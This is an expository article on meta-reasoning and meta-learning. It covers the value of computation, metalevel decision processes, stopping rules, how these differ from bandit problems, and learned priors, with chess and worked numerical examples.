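# Meta-reasoning and meta-learning: choosing what to compute and learning how to learn

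## What the two ideas are and how they differ

Meta-reasoning is deciding which computations to do on a problem, and when to stop and act, given that computation takes time and other resources. Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is improving a learning procedure through experience of many related tasks. Computer scientists and psychologists study both, in machines and in people. A chess player, for example, does both.

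A club chess player with ten minutes for the whole game sees an obvious recapture. The player can make it at once or spend a minute checking whether it loses to some reply four or five moves later. That minute might turn up a better move, but it leaves less time for every later decision, and a player who runs out of time loses. Deciding which line to check first, how far to follow it, and when to stop and move is meta-reasoning. The same player might also learn a new opening in ten games when a beginner would need a hundred, because thousands of games in other openings have taught them what tends to matter in the first dozen moves and where to look for the mistake after an early loss. This is meta-learning, because the earlier games improved how the player learns openings, even though none of them used this one.

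Chess players in timed games seem to ration their thinking sensibly. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to search each position one step deep and fifteen steps deep. They defined the benefit of thinking as the gain in the probability of winning from playing the deeper search's move, which was zero when both searches picked the same move. Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. When it rose from zero to 0.4, they spent an average of about 0.67 seconds longer on a move in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. The link was tighter among stronger players. A shallow computer search is only a rough stand-in for a human first impression, but the pattern held when Russek and colleagues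 varied the method. They don't assume that players consciously weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, only that their behaviour comes close to what such weighing would produce.

Evidence for the other half of the example is thinner. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,873 Lichess players over months or years. Time spent planning before moves and the diversity of the opening positions a player met both predicted improvement. The second result fits the idea that varied experience makes people better learners, but it is a correlation, and players who seek out variety may differ in other ways. Experience also gives players a lot of plain knowledge. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) estimates that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, and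 a memorised move helps only when its position turns up. Past experience can also mislead. In Chess960, which scrambles the pieces' starting places, players tend to keep their usual first moves even though these may no longer work well, according to Science News' *Chess players rely on familiar moves even when the game changes*.

### Limited computation and limited data

In *Doing more with less*, Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues (2019) described meta-reasoning and meta-learning as answers to two different shortages, one of computation and the other of data. They observed that artificial intelligence systems were using more and more computation and data to solve very specific problems, while human minds solve a wide range of problems with a fixed amount of computation and limited experience. They defined meta-reasoning as "deciding how to allocate computational resources" and meta-learning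 as "modeling the learning environment to make better use of limited data". A learner that models its learning environment learns what its tasks have in common, so it needs fewer examples of the next one.

In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, a paper on how language models reason, Oh and Gobet (2025) write that meta-reasoning makes the best use of time and cognitive effort "within a task", while meta-learning improves the acquisition of knowledge "across tasks".

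| | Meta-reasoning | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| What is chosen | The next computation, or stopping to act | The learning procedure, including its starting assumptions |
| What is scarce | Time and computing power | Data about the new task |
| When the cost is paid | During the task, with each computation | Mostly beforehand, over many earlier tasks |

The last row matters because meta-learning can still take a lot of data and computation overall, since the earlier tasks can require enormous amounts of both. It moves that demand to a time when the learner has more to spare. The two ideas also overlap more than a table can show. A chess player who learns over a thousand games which kinds of position benefit from longer thought has used experience across tasks to get better at directing effort within one.

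Data is scarcer for some learners than for others. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that everything a person learns in a lifetime comes from well under a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. People who build machines can often buy more data, and may find that easier than giving the machine better starting assumptions. Meta-learning is useful when they can't get more data, as in sciences with few observations, or in software that has to adapt to a new user before that person stops using it.

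### The concepts both ideas rely on

A **task** is a single problem with its own goal and its own facts to discover, such as learning one opening. A **task family** is a set of tasks with shared structure. Theorists treat it as a probability distribution from which each new task is drawn, so some tasks are more likely than others. Without shared structure, learning earlier tasks doesn't help with the next one, which is why players have trouble with Chess960.

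An agent's **belief** is the set of probabilities it assigns to the ways the world might be. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise it. For a hypothesis $h$ and a new piece of data $d$,

$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h),$$

where $p(h)$ is the prior, the probability before the data, and $p(h \mid d)$ is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Suppose a player gives a 20 percent chance that the opponent has prepared for this opening at home. Prepared opponents reply instantly nine times in ten, unprepared ones three times in ten. After one instant reply the probability of preparation rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent. That figure serves as the prior for the next observation, and a second instant reply takes it to about 69 percent (provided that, given the opponent's preparation, one fast reply tells us nothing further about the next). The prior does much of the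 work when data are few. It is one form of what machine-learning researchers call **inductive bias**, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes, and acquiring a good one is the aim of most meta-learning.

**Utility** is a number for how good an outcome is, and **expected utility** is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The classical theory of rationality tells an agent to take the action $a$ with the largest value of

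$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\,u(x),$$

where $x$ runs over outcomes and $u(x)$ is the utility of each. Say the player can choose a sharp line worth 0.8 against an unprepared opponent and 0.3 against a prepared one, or a quiet line worth 0.55 against either. At a 20 percent chance of preparation the sharp line is worth 0.70, and at 43 percent about 0.59, so it remains the better choice. At 69 percent it is worth about 0.45, and the player should switch to the quiet line.

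In that example, the player's belief changed because the opponent did something, but it can also change because the player thinks. In meta-reasoning, a **computation** is an internal step, such as following a line of play in the head or searching memory, that changes what the agent believes without changing the board. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), an agent that cannot compute any further takes the action with the highest expected utility under its current belief. An agent that can compute must first choose whether to do so, since each computation has a cost and may change its belief, and therefore its action. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus that cost.

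Most problems require more than one choice. In a **sequential decision process**, each action helps determine the situation, or state, in which the agent makes its next choice, and rewards arrive along the way or at the end. If the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, it is called a Markov decision process. A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every state. For example, "When short of time, trade queens" could be part of a chess player's policy. Griffiths (2019) observes in *Humans*, a talk on the limits of human cognition, that thinking has the same form. An agent carries out one computation after another and has to choose each based on the results of the previous ones.

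**Reinforcement learning** is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that led to more of them. It often uses an artificial neural network, which can hold information in its weights and in its activity. The **weights** are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, and training usually changes them slowly, over many examples. The **activity** is the pattern of values across those units as the network processes an input. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so earlier inputs influence its response to later ones, and its behaviour can change from moment to moment while its weights stay fixed. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes systems that use this property. Training on many tasks sets their weights, and their activity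 then tracks the current task.

The remaining term is **resource-rational**, which describes an agent that makes the best use of limited computational resources, taking into account how much it uses. Classical rationality requires the best action, however hard it is to work out, while resource-rationality requires the best strategy the agent's resources allow. The two standards can lead to very different judgements of the same behaviour. The talk's example is the common tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme events such as shark attacks. Someone deciding whether to go snorkelling cannot consider every possible outcome, so they imagine a few. If they imagine each outcome in proportion to how often it really occurs, their estimates will be right on average but erratic, because a small sample will usually miss the rare disaster.

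Someone who judges a gamble by imagining a few outcomes can miss the disastrous one. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, the chance that $n$ imagined rounds all miss the bullet is $(5/6)^n$, which falls below one in a thousand only at 38 rounds. (The talk gives about 51, which is the figure for one in ten thousand.) The sampling scheme that gives the least variable estimate imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the absolute value of its utility. This scheme exaggerates the risk from sharks, but it reaches a sensible decision from far fewer samples. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod raised the human appetite for sugar and fat, Griffiths replied that limited computation need not explain every case of suboptimal behaviour.

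### Where the terms came from

Meta-reasoning grew out of decision theory. In 1968 the decision analyst James Matheson treated analysis as something one might pay for. A firm preparing a bid can run a simulation or a numerical calculation to learn more about the quantities it is unsure of, and Matheson showed how to value each procedure by what it contributes to the main decision. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good separated ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Herbert Simon, who had long argued that real decision-makers have limited powers of deliberation, wrote in 1976 about finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

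In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian review the contributions of Good and Simon and identify a difficulty in them. Good applied type II rationality to chess programs, where the computations are steps in exploring the tree of possible moves. A fully type II program would carry out the sequence of steps that leads to the best choice of move in the time allowed, but finding that sequence may take far more computation than choosing the move. Good's own procedure was simple enough to be nearly practical, but that simplicity also made it far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian proposed judging the agent's whole program instead of its deliberation on any single decision, a standard they call bounded optimality.

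Learning to learn began in psychology, decades before computer scientists took it up. Harry Harlow reported in 1949 that monkeys given a series of small choice problems, each with new objects, eventually learned to solve a new one after a single trial. For machine learning, Griffiths cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis on self-referential learning and *Learning to Learn*, a volume edited by Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt and first published in 1998. Early experiments showed that neural networks could discover their own learning rules, but Wang dates the surge of interest to the much later arrival of deep networks, which have many layers and need large amounts of data.

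Because the two ideas have separate origins, their vocabulary has never quite settled. Wang lists meta-reasoning among the ways humans meta-learn. *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022), a survey of computer models of behaviour, says that meta-learning relies on introspection to work out how best to use the available resources, a description that better fits meta-reasoning. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja write that "metareasoning" is an overloaded term with no agreed definition. They quote the psychologist Ann Brown, who called research into metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

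Psychologists often use "metareasoning" for something broader than choosing computations. In *Metareasoning*, Ball and Richardson (2025) use it for the processes by which people monitor and control their own reasoning. Control includes putting in more effort, changing strategy and giving up, and corresponds fairly closely to the decision-theoretic idea. Monitoring is the ongoing sense of how well the thinking is going, which people feel as certainty or doubt. In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. According to the framework that Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson published in 2017, monitoring affects control here because only people who doubt their first answer go on to check it. But the feeling is a poor guide on puzzles of this kind. In experiments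 by André Mata that Ball and Richardson describe, people who got them wrong were about as confident as people who had answered general-knowledge questions correctly.

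## How an agent can decide what to compute and when to stop

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. The first is worth 0.5 for certain. The second is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent doesn't know the second option's success rate and considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). Before choosing, it can simulate the second option as many times as it likes. Each simulation succeeds with the same probability as the real option and reduces the agent's final payoff by 0.01. How many simulations should it run?

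Without any simulation the second option is worth 0.5 on average, so the two options tie and the agent expects 0.5 whichever it takes.

### The value of one computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of a search as a decision with its own utility, like an action in the world. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the derivation of this utility that Russell and Wefald later gave in their book *Do the Right Thing*.

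Let $\alpha$ be the action the agent would take now, and $\alpha_S$ the action it would take after a computation $S$. If the only cost is time, and its price depends only on how long $S$ lasts, the value of the computation is

$$V(S) = \big[U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\big] - TC(|S|),$$

where $U$ is the utility of an action apart from any delay and $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of the time. The bracket is the benefit. When $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha$ are the same action the benefit is zero, so a computation that leaves the choice unchanged is a pure loss, however interesting its result.

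An agent can't apply this formula directly, because it doesn't know the true utilities (if it did, it would have no reason to think). It has to use estimates, and to average over the results the computation might produce. Write $\mu_i$ for the present estimate of option $i$, $\mu_i'$ for the estimate after the computation, and $c$ for the cost. The expected value of the computation is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big] - \max_i \mu_i - c.$$

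If the computation concerns one option other than the current favourite, the benefit takes a simpler form, which Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes as

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the favourite's value and $p(x)$ is the probability density of the other option's new estimate. Only estimates above $\alpha$ contribute, since with any other estimate the agent still chooses the favourite.

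In the example, a uniform prior and a record of $s$ successes and $f$ failures give an estimated success rate of $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. One success therefore raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. The two results are equally likely. After a success the agent takes the second option, and after a failure it takes the sure 0.5, so it expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.583.$$

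The first simulation adds 0.083 before its cost and 0.073 after it. The agent should run it.

The second option looks no better on average than before, because half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3 is still 1/2. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, ask why an agent should compute if its estimates don't change in expectation. They answer that the agent cares about the best of its options, and the expected value of the best one rises as uncertainty falls. This is because the agent can choose an option if its estimate rises and switch to another if it falls.

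In Russell's procedure, an agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, then takes the action that looks best.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

Suppose the first simulation is a success, so the second option's estimate is 2/3. A second simulation would succeed with probability 2/3 and raise the estimate to 3/4. Otherwise it would fail and lower the estimate to 1/2, level with the sure option. In neither case does the agent gain by switching. Its expected reward is

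$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23,$$

exactly what it already had. The benefit is zero, the cost is 0.01, and a myopic rule, which values each computation as if it were the last one allowed, stops here.

After one success, the agent should not stop yet. Suppose it plans to run one more simulation, stop if that succeeds, and run another if it fails. It runs the second only when the record is one success and one failure, which happens one time in three and puts the estimate at 1/2. A success then raises the estimate to 3/5, while a failure lowers it to 2/5 and the agent takes the alternative worth 1/2. The agent therefore expects $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.55$ from the second simulation, a gain of 0.05, so the plan as a whole gains $0.05/3 \approx 0.017$. Each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and the agent always runs one and runs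 another a third of the time, so the expected reduction is $0.01 + 0.01/3 \approx 0.013$. The plan is worth about 0.003 more than stopping.

The first of those two simulations has no benefit of its own, but it sometimes brings the agent to a position where the second is valuable. A one-step lookahead rule does not account for that, so it assigns the first simulation no value. Similarly, a chess player who finds one awkward reply to a promising move may not be put off the move, but they then know where to look for a second.

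Russell and Wefald, who invented the method, called their version the single-step assumption and showed it to be "untenable in general". It still worked well in the board game Othello. Russell tested a program of this kind against alpha-beta search, the standard method of looking a fixed number of moves ahead while skipping branches that cannot affect the choice. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Against a six-move search, the metareasoning program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to settle which program was stronger, but a sixtyfold saving in positions is unlikely to be luck. One likely reason the assumption worked well here is that evaluating an Othello position gives a number on a fine scale, so a single evaluation often has some chance of changing the agent's current choice. An agent whose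 simulations return only success or failure gets stuck more easily.

The myopic rule can stop computing too early but never too late. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the myopic rule would continue, an optimal agent would too. The optimal agent could also run one computation and then stop, so if that plan is better than stopping immediately, the optimal plan must be too.

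### Thinking as a sequential decision problem

To value a computation correctly, an agent has to take into account the computations that may follow it. Hay and colleagues do this by writing the whole course of deliberation as a Markov decision process. They begin with a probability model containing the unknown utilities $U_1,\dots,U_k$ of the options and a set of computations the agent could perform, each of which is a random variable whose value is its result. The metalevel decision process then has these parts:

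- **States.** A state is the list of results so far, $\langle e_1,\dots,e_n\rangle$, and the agent starts with an empty list. One further state, $\bot$, means that deliberation is over.
- **Actions.** The agent can perform any computation still open to it, or stop.
- **Transitions.** Performing a computation $E$ adds its result $e$ to the list, with probability $P(E=e \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)$. Stopping leads to $\bot$.
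- **Rewards.** Each computation earns $-c$. Stopping in state $s$ earns $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, where $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ given the results in $s$.

A policy for this process is a metalevel policy. If $N$ is the number of computations it ends up performing and $S_N$ the state in which it stops, its value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\big],$$

the expected quality of the final choice minus the expected bill for thinking.

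In the example the order of the results doesn't matter, so the numbers of successes and failures, $(s,f)$, are a sufficient description of the state. Writing $\mu$ for $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s,f) = \max\Big\{\max(\tfrac12,\mu),\; -c + \mu\,V(s{+}1,f) + (1-\mu)\,V(s,f{+}1)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of running one more simulation and making the best choices from then on. The equation defines each value in terms of later ones, so solving it has to start from a point by which the agent is certain to have stopped simulating.

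The myopic rule, for all its faults, supplies that point. A single simulation is most useful when the two options are level. If they are level after $n$ simulations, a success raises the estimate by $1/(2(n+3))$ and happens half the time, so the gain is

$$\frac{1}{4(n+3)}.$$

This is 1/12 at the start and 1/20 after two simulations, as before. After 22 simulations it is 1/100, which equals the cost of a simulation. From then on, no single simulation can be worth more than its cost, whatever the record.

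Although the myopic rule can stop too early, it is right to stop after 22 simulations, because from then on it would stop in every state the agent could reach. In any plan that continues past 22 simulations, the last one costs at least as much as it gains, so the agent does no worse by dropping it. The same is then true of the one before, and so on back to the 22nd. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that, with a sure option worth $\lambda$, the optimal policy performs at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ computations, which is never more than $1/(4c) - 3$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$, the limit is 22.

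There are only 276 possible records of 22 simulations or fewer, so the equation is easy to solve by working backwards. These are the states that an optimal agent can reach:

| Successes and failures | Estimated success rate | Best action | Gain over stopping at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | Simulate | 0.0768 |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0.67 or 0.33 | Simulate | 0.0034 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | Simulate | 0.0403 |
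| 2 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 0.60 or 0.40 | Simulate | 0.0003 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | Simulate | 0.0257 |
| 3 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 0.57 or 0.43 | Stop | 0 |
| Any lead of two | 0.75 or 0.25, 0.67 or 0.33 | Stop | 0 |

The decision whether to simulate again is closest after two successes and one failure. The next simulation fails with probability 0.4, and a failure would make the options level again. A simulation from there has an expected gain of 1/28, or about 0.0257 after subtracting its cost of 0.01. Since $0.4 \times 0.0257 \approx 0.0103$, which is slightly more than the cost of the next simulation, the agent should run it. After three successes and two failures, the same calculation gives $\tfrac37 \times (\tfrac1{36} - 0.01) \approx 0.0076$, which is less than the cost, so the agent should stop.

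In this problem the optimal agent runs between two and five simulations, with an average of 2.8, far below the limit of 22. The simulations improve its choice by 0.105 and carry a penalty of 0.028, for a net gain of 0.077. The myopic rule runs one simulation, for a net gain of 0.073. Looking ahead therefore adds very little here, a third of the penalty for one simulation, but it matters more when there are many options to examine.

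Cognitive scientists and roboticists now use the same formalism. Oh and Gobet describe models by Frederick Callaway and coworkers that treat human planning as a metalevel decision process and treat recall as a memory search that a person must decide when to abandon. In robotics, the assumption that computation carries a fixed penalty is often the first one researchers drop. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, consider a robot that crosses a radioactive area and absorbs more radiation if it stops to plan in a bad spot. Each state in their model combines the robot's position with the internal condition of its planning program, and at each step the robot either plans or moves. A myopic rule does badly here because it doesn't account for the robot absorbing less radiation if it plans a few metres further on.

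### How long can thinking go on?

The limit of 22 depends on details of the example. A more general bound comes from asking what it would be worth to know the answer outright. Hay and colleagues prove that in any metalevel decision process the expected number of computations under the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i\Big).$$

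The bracketed term is the value of perfect information, the expected improvement if the agent learned the true utilities before it chose. Thinking can't improve the choice by more than perfect information would, and an optimal agent can't expect to end up worse off than if it had stopped at once. The utility it expects to give up by computing, $c\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, therefore can't exceed the value of perfect information.

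An agent that knew in advance whether the second option would succeed would get 1 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. That is 0.25 better than choosing blind, so the expected number of simulations can't exceed 25. The bound can be tightened because simulations can reveal only the success rate, not the outcome of the one real attempt. An agent that knew the rate would expect the larger of 0.5 and that rate, which averages 0.625, so the bound falls to 12.5. The true average is 2.8, well below both bounds.

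These bounds apply to the average, so an unlucky agent can think for much longer. Suppose the sure option is unchanged, but the second option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and each simulation reduces the net payoff by 0.005. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the odds are $2^{s-f}$. The best rule is to continue until either successes or failures lead by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and gives an average net gain of 0.032, compared with 0.023 for stopping at a lead of one and 0.030 for waiting for a lead of three.

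From a level record, the next two simulations restore the level with probability 4/9. (The paper gives 1/3, but one success and one failure, in either order, have probability $2\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13$.) The agent then has the same belief and prospects as when it started, so if thinking was worthwhile before, it still is. The chance that the agent is still undecided after 20 simulations is about three in 10,000, but there is no upper limit on how many it might run. With the uniform prior, the agent can infer from a level record after many simulations that the true rate is probably close to 0.5, so it has little to learn from further thought.

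Hay and colleagues use this example to show that an agent can rationally spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Knowing the true success rate would be worth 0.083, but about one time in 660 the agent is still level after 16 simulations and goes on to at least 18, by which point it has spent 0.09 or more. Continuing is rational because the agent can't recover what it has already spent, and the next simulation is still worth its cost. The agent does stop eventually, with probability one, since a policy with an infinite expected number of computations would have an infinitely bad value.

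### More options and more moves

The exact solution takes a few hundred small sums with one unknown option, but with 25 the number of possible records is astronomical. Exact metareasoning is intractable for most problems of realistic size. Hay and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which applies when each computation tells the agent about only one option. To value a simulation of an option, the agent assumes that all its later simulations will be of that option too. It can then look any number of steps ahead, but it ignores possible simulations of other options.

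The blinkered policy breaks a large problem into small ones. For each option, the agent assumes that the best of the others is worth exactly its current estimate, which leaves the problem with one unknown option that was already solved. The work for each option doesn't grow with the number of other options. The policy considers every plan the myopic rule considers and more, so its estimate of a computation's value always lies between the myopic estimate and the true value. It is optimal in the original example, where there is only one option to examine. With several, it can still undervalue a simulation whose main use is to show whether another option is worth examining.

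Another limitation is the assumption that the agent makes only one choice, whereas a player in a game will think again after the opponent replies. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two rooms and then takes the money from one box in that room. One room has two boxes and the other has five, and the amount in each box is drawn at random from the same distribution. If the agent must pick a box blind, the rooms are equally good. If it can look inside the boxes after entering, it should choose the room with five. For amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two boxes averages 2/3 and the best of five averages 5/6. Sezener and Dayan therefore distinguish an action's static value, which assumes no further thought, from its dynamic value, which assumes the agent will later resolve all its remaining uncertainty. The action's actual value to any real agent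 lies between these two.

All of this assumes that the agent has a correct probability model of its environment. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) starts from the same kind of success-or-failure example but drops that assumption, so the agent must learn about its environment while deciding how much to reason. Budd and colleagues note that the added complexity has so far limited the approach to very small problems.

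### Why this is not a bandit problem

Choosing which option to simulate looks a lot like a well-known problem in statistics. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payout rates, and must decide which to play next. Playing a machine both earns money and reveals something about it, so the gambler has to balance exploration against profit. A popular rule, UCB1, plays the machine with the largest value of

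$$\bar{X}_i + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is machine $i$'s average payout so far, $n_i$ the number of times the gambler has played it, $N$ the total number of plays and $C$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for machines the gambler has neglected. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied UCB1 at every level of a game tree to decide which line of play to simulate next. Their method, UCT, became the core of a very successful generation of Go programs.

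But a gambler who plays a bad machine gets a bad payout, whereas an agent loses the same 0.01 whether it simulates a bad option or a good one. Suppose the first simulation in the example had failed, leaving the second option at 1/3. Trying that option for real would mean giving up a sure 0.5 for an expected 0.33, a loss of 0.17 in exchange for information. Simulating it takes away only 0.01. As the table shows, further simulation is worth exactly as much after one failure as after one success, because its value depends on how easily the result could change the choice. A bandit rule would favor continuing much more strongly after the success. It would also keep trying the sure option from time to time, which teaches the agent nothing.

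Hay and colleagues conclude that bandit rules too rarely examine options that currently look poor, and that they don't specify when to stop because their designers meant them for an endless series of plays.

Choosing computations also differs mathematically from playing a bandit problem. The statistician John Gittins proved that, for a large class of bandit problems, the gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score based only on its own record and choosing the machine with the highest score. No such score exists in general for computations. In a counterexample from the same paper, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and another either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case, and finding out the value of either reduces the return by 0.2. If a third option has a known value of 0, it is best to look at the first option first, for an expected net return of 1.05 against 1.01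 for starting with the second. If the third option is worth 1, it is best to start with the second, for 1.20 against 1.14. The order reverses even though the two uncertain options are the same, because an agent that finds the second is worth only 0.25 can now take the third instead.

Early experiments supported the theory. Hay and colleagues compared several rules on problems with 25 unknown options, penalizing each rule for the simulations it ran and for how far its chosen option fell short of the best one. The blinkered policy did best across a wide range of penalties per simulation. The myopic rule stopped improving as this penalty fell, because it soon reached states where no single result could change its choice. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, so it also chose simulations poorly.

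Go was a harder test, as a Go program has no trustworthy prior over the value of its moves. For such cases they derived an upper limit on the value of $N$ more simulations of an option $i$ that is not the current favourite $\alpha$:

$$\frac{2N(1-\bar{X}_\alpha)}{n_i}\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar{X}_\alpha-\bar{X}_i)^2\,n_i\big).$$

The fraction limits how far the option's average could rise above the favourite's, and the exponential limits the probability that it overtakes the favourite. An option that is far behind after many simulations has almost no chance of overtaking, so it gets no more simulations. A rule based on this limit always did considerably better than UCB1 on the 25-option problems with fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations.

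They then built the rule into Pachi, a strong Go program of the time, using it to choose among the program's immediate moves and UCT deeper in the tree. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against ordinary UCT. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. Part of it came from stopping early on easy moves and saving the unused simulations for later ones, which helps little when simulations are very scarce or plentiful. Pachi's UCT engine was not its strongest, and the tests predate AlphaGo, so for Go itself they are of historical interest. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* later described a class of metalevel policies that includes both UCT and AlphaGo's method of choosing simulations.

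Sezener and Dayan revisited the comparison using a method that looks several moves ahead. On artificial trees with 128 endpoints and at most 128 simulations, it beat both UCT and the earlier value-based method, though a Bayesian version of UCT matched it when the endpoints' values were unrelated to one another. Their method also did best at peg solitaire when simulations were few. Working out the value of each computation can itself take a lot of computation, so the method is worth using only when the simulations do too.

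### Can an ideal reasoner learn anything by thinking?

The calculation depends on the agent being uncertain how its simulations will turn out, and standard probability theory doesn't allow that uncertainty. Its axioms assign probability 1 to every logical truth, and a program's output follows logically from its code and inputs. An ideal Bayesian who knows the code and inputs therefore already knows the result of every computation it could run. Putting random numbers into the simulator doesn't help, because an ideal Bayesian could deduce the option's exact success rate from the code and would have no use for a sample. For this agent, every computation would use resources and bring no benefit, so it should never think. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It is a particular problem for metareasoning, which uses probability theory to calculate the value of computations,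 because that theory describes an agent that doesn't need to compute.

I. J. Good replied that probabilities can change through thought alone, and he called these dynamic probabilities. A chess player considering a sacrifice can see the whole board and knows all the rules, but may still give the sacrifice a 40 percent chance of being sound, then raise the figure to 90 percent after five minutes of analysis. The first estimate was reasonable because it reflected what the player had worked out by then.

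The metalevel decision process makes this idea precise. It treats the result of a computation as a random variable, like the result of an experiment, and the agent updates on it by Bayes' rule. Sezener and Dayan call the uncertainty in their model "computational", meaning that the agent knows how the environment works and is uncertain only about what follows from that knowledge. Such an agent is perfectly coherent within the model, but it falls short of the ideal because the model leaves out the logical connection between a program's code and its output, which a limited agent can't follow without doing the computation.

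Good's reply is enough to justify the calculations, but it doesn't settle where the agent should get its probabilities for results it hasn't yet computed. Past computations of the same kind are a good source. For Othello, Russell used statistics from earlier play to estimate how the value of a position was likely to change on closer examination. The uniform prior in the example isn't based on such data, but an agent that had met many options of this kind could replace it with the success rates it had found.

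## How a system can learn to learn from a family of tasks

An agent that replaces its uniform prior with one based on the success rates of earlier options is doing a form of meta-learning, because it has less to learn about the next option. Other forms of meta-learning use no explicit prior.

Meta-learning methods all run one learning process inside another. The **inner loop** learns a single task from that task's data. The **outer loop** works across tasks and adjusts the inner loop so that it learns the next task better. In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) call anything the outer loop can adjust a meta-parameter. It may be a prior, a network's starting weights, the whole learning procedure, or a single number such as the inner loop's learning rate.

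Write $\theta$ for the meta-parameters, $D$ for a small set of data from a task $T$, and $A_\theta(D)$ for the predictor that the inner loop produces from $D$. The outer loop looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_T\big(A_\theta(D)\big)\big],$$

where $L_T$ is the error on fresh data from the same task. The data have to be fresh because an inner loop that merely memorised $D$ would make no errors on $D$ and still be useless. The average over $T$ runs across the whole task family, so common kinds of task count for more than rare ones. In effect, as Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, point out, whole tasks take the place that single examples have in ordinary training.

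### Learning a prior

Binz and colleagues use the example of a biologist who has discovered a new species of insect, measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose the mean lengths of insect species follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Then the plain average of the three measurements, 14.3 cm, is probably a little too high. Species that long are uncommon, so the measurements reflect both a long species and some luck.

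Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence by weighting each according to its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

$$\frac{\dfrac{10}{3^2}+\dfrac{16+12+15}{2^2}}{\dfrac{1}{3^2}+\dfrac{3}{2^2}}=\frac{427}{31}\approx 13.8\text{ cm}.$$

Each specimen has a weight of 1/4 and the prior a weight of 1/9, so the biologist's knowledge of other species counts for slightly less than half as much as one specimen. The biologist can also update the estimate one specimen at a time, which moves it from 10 cm to 14.2, then 13.3, then 13.8. For the next insect, the biologist should predict a normal distribution around 13.8 cm with a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. This is wider than 2 cm because the species' true mean is still uncertain.

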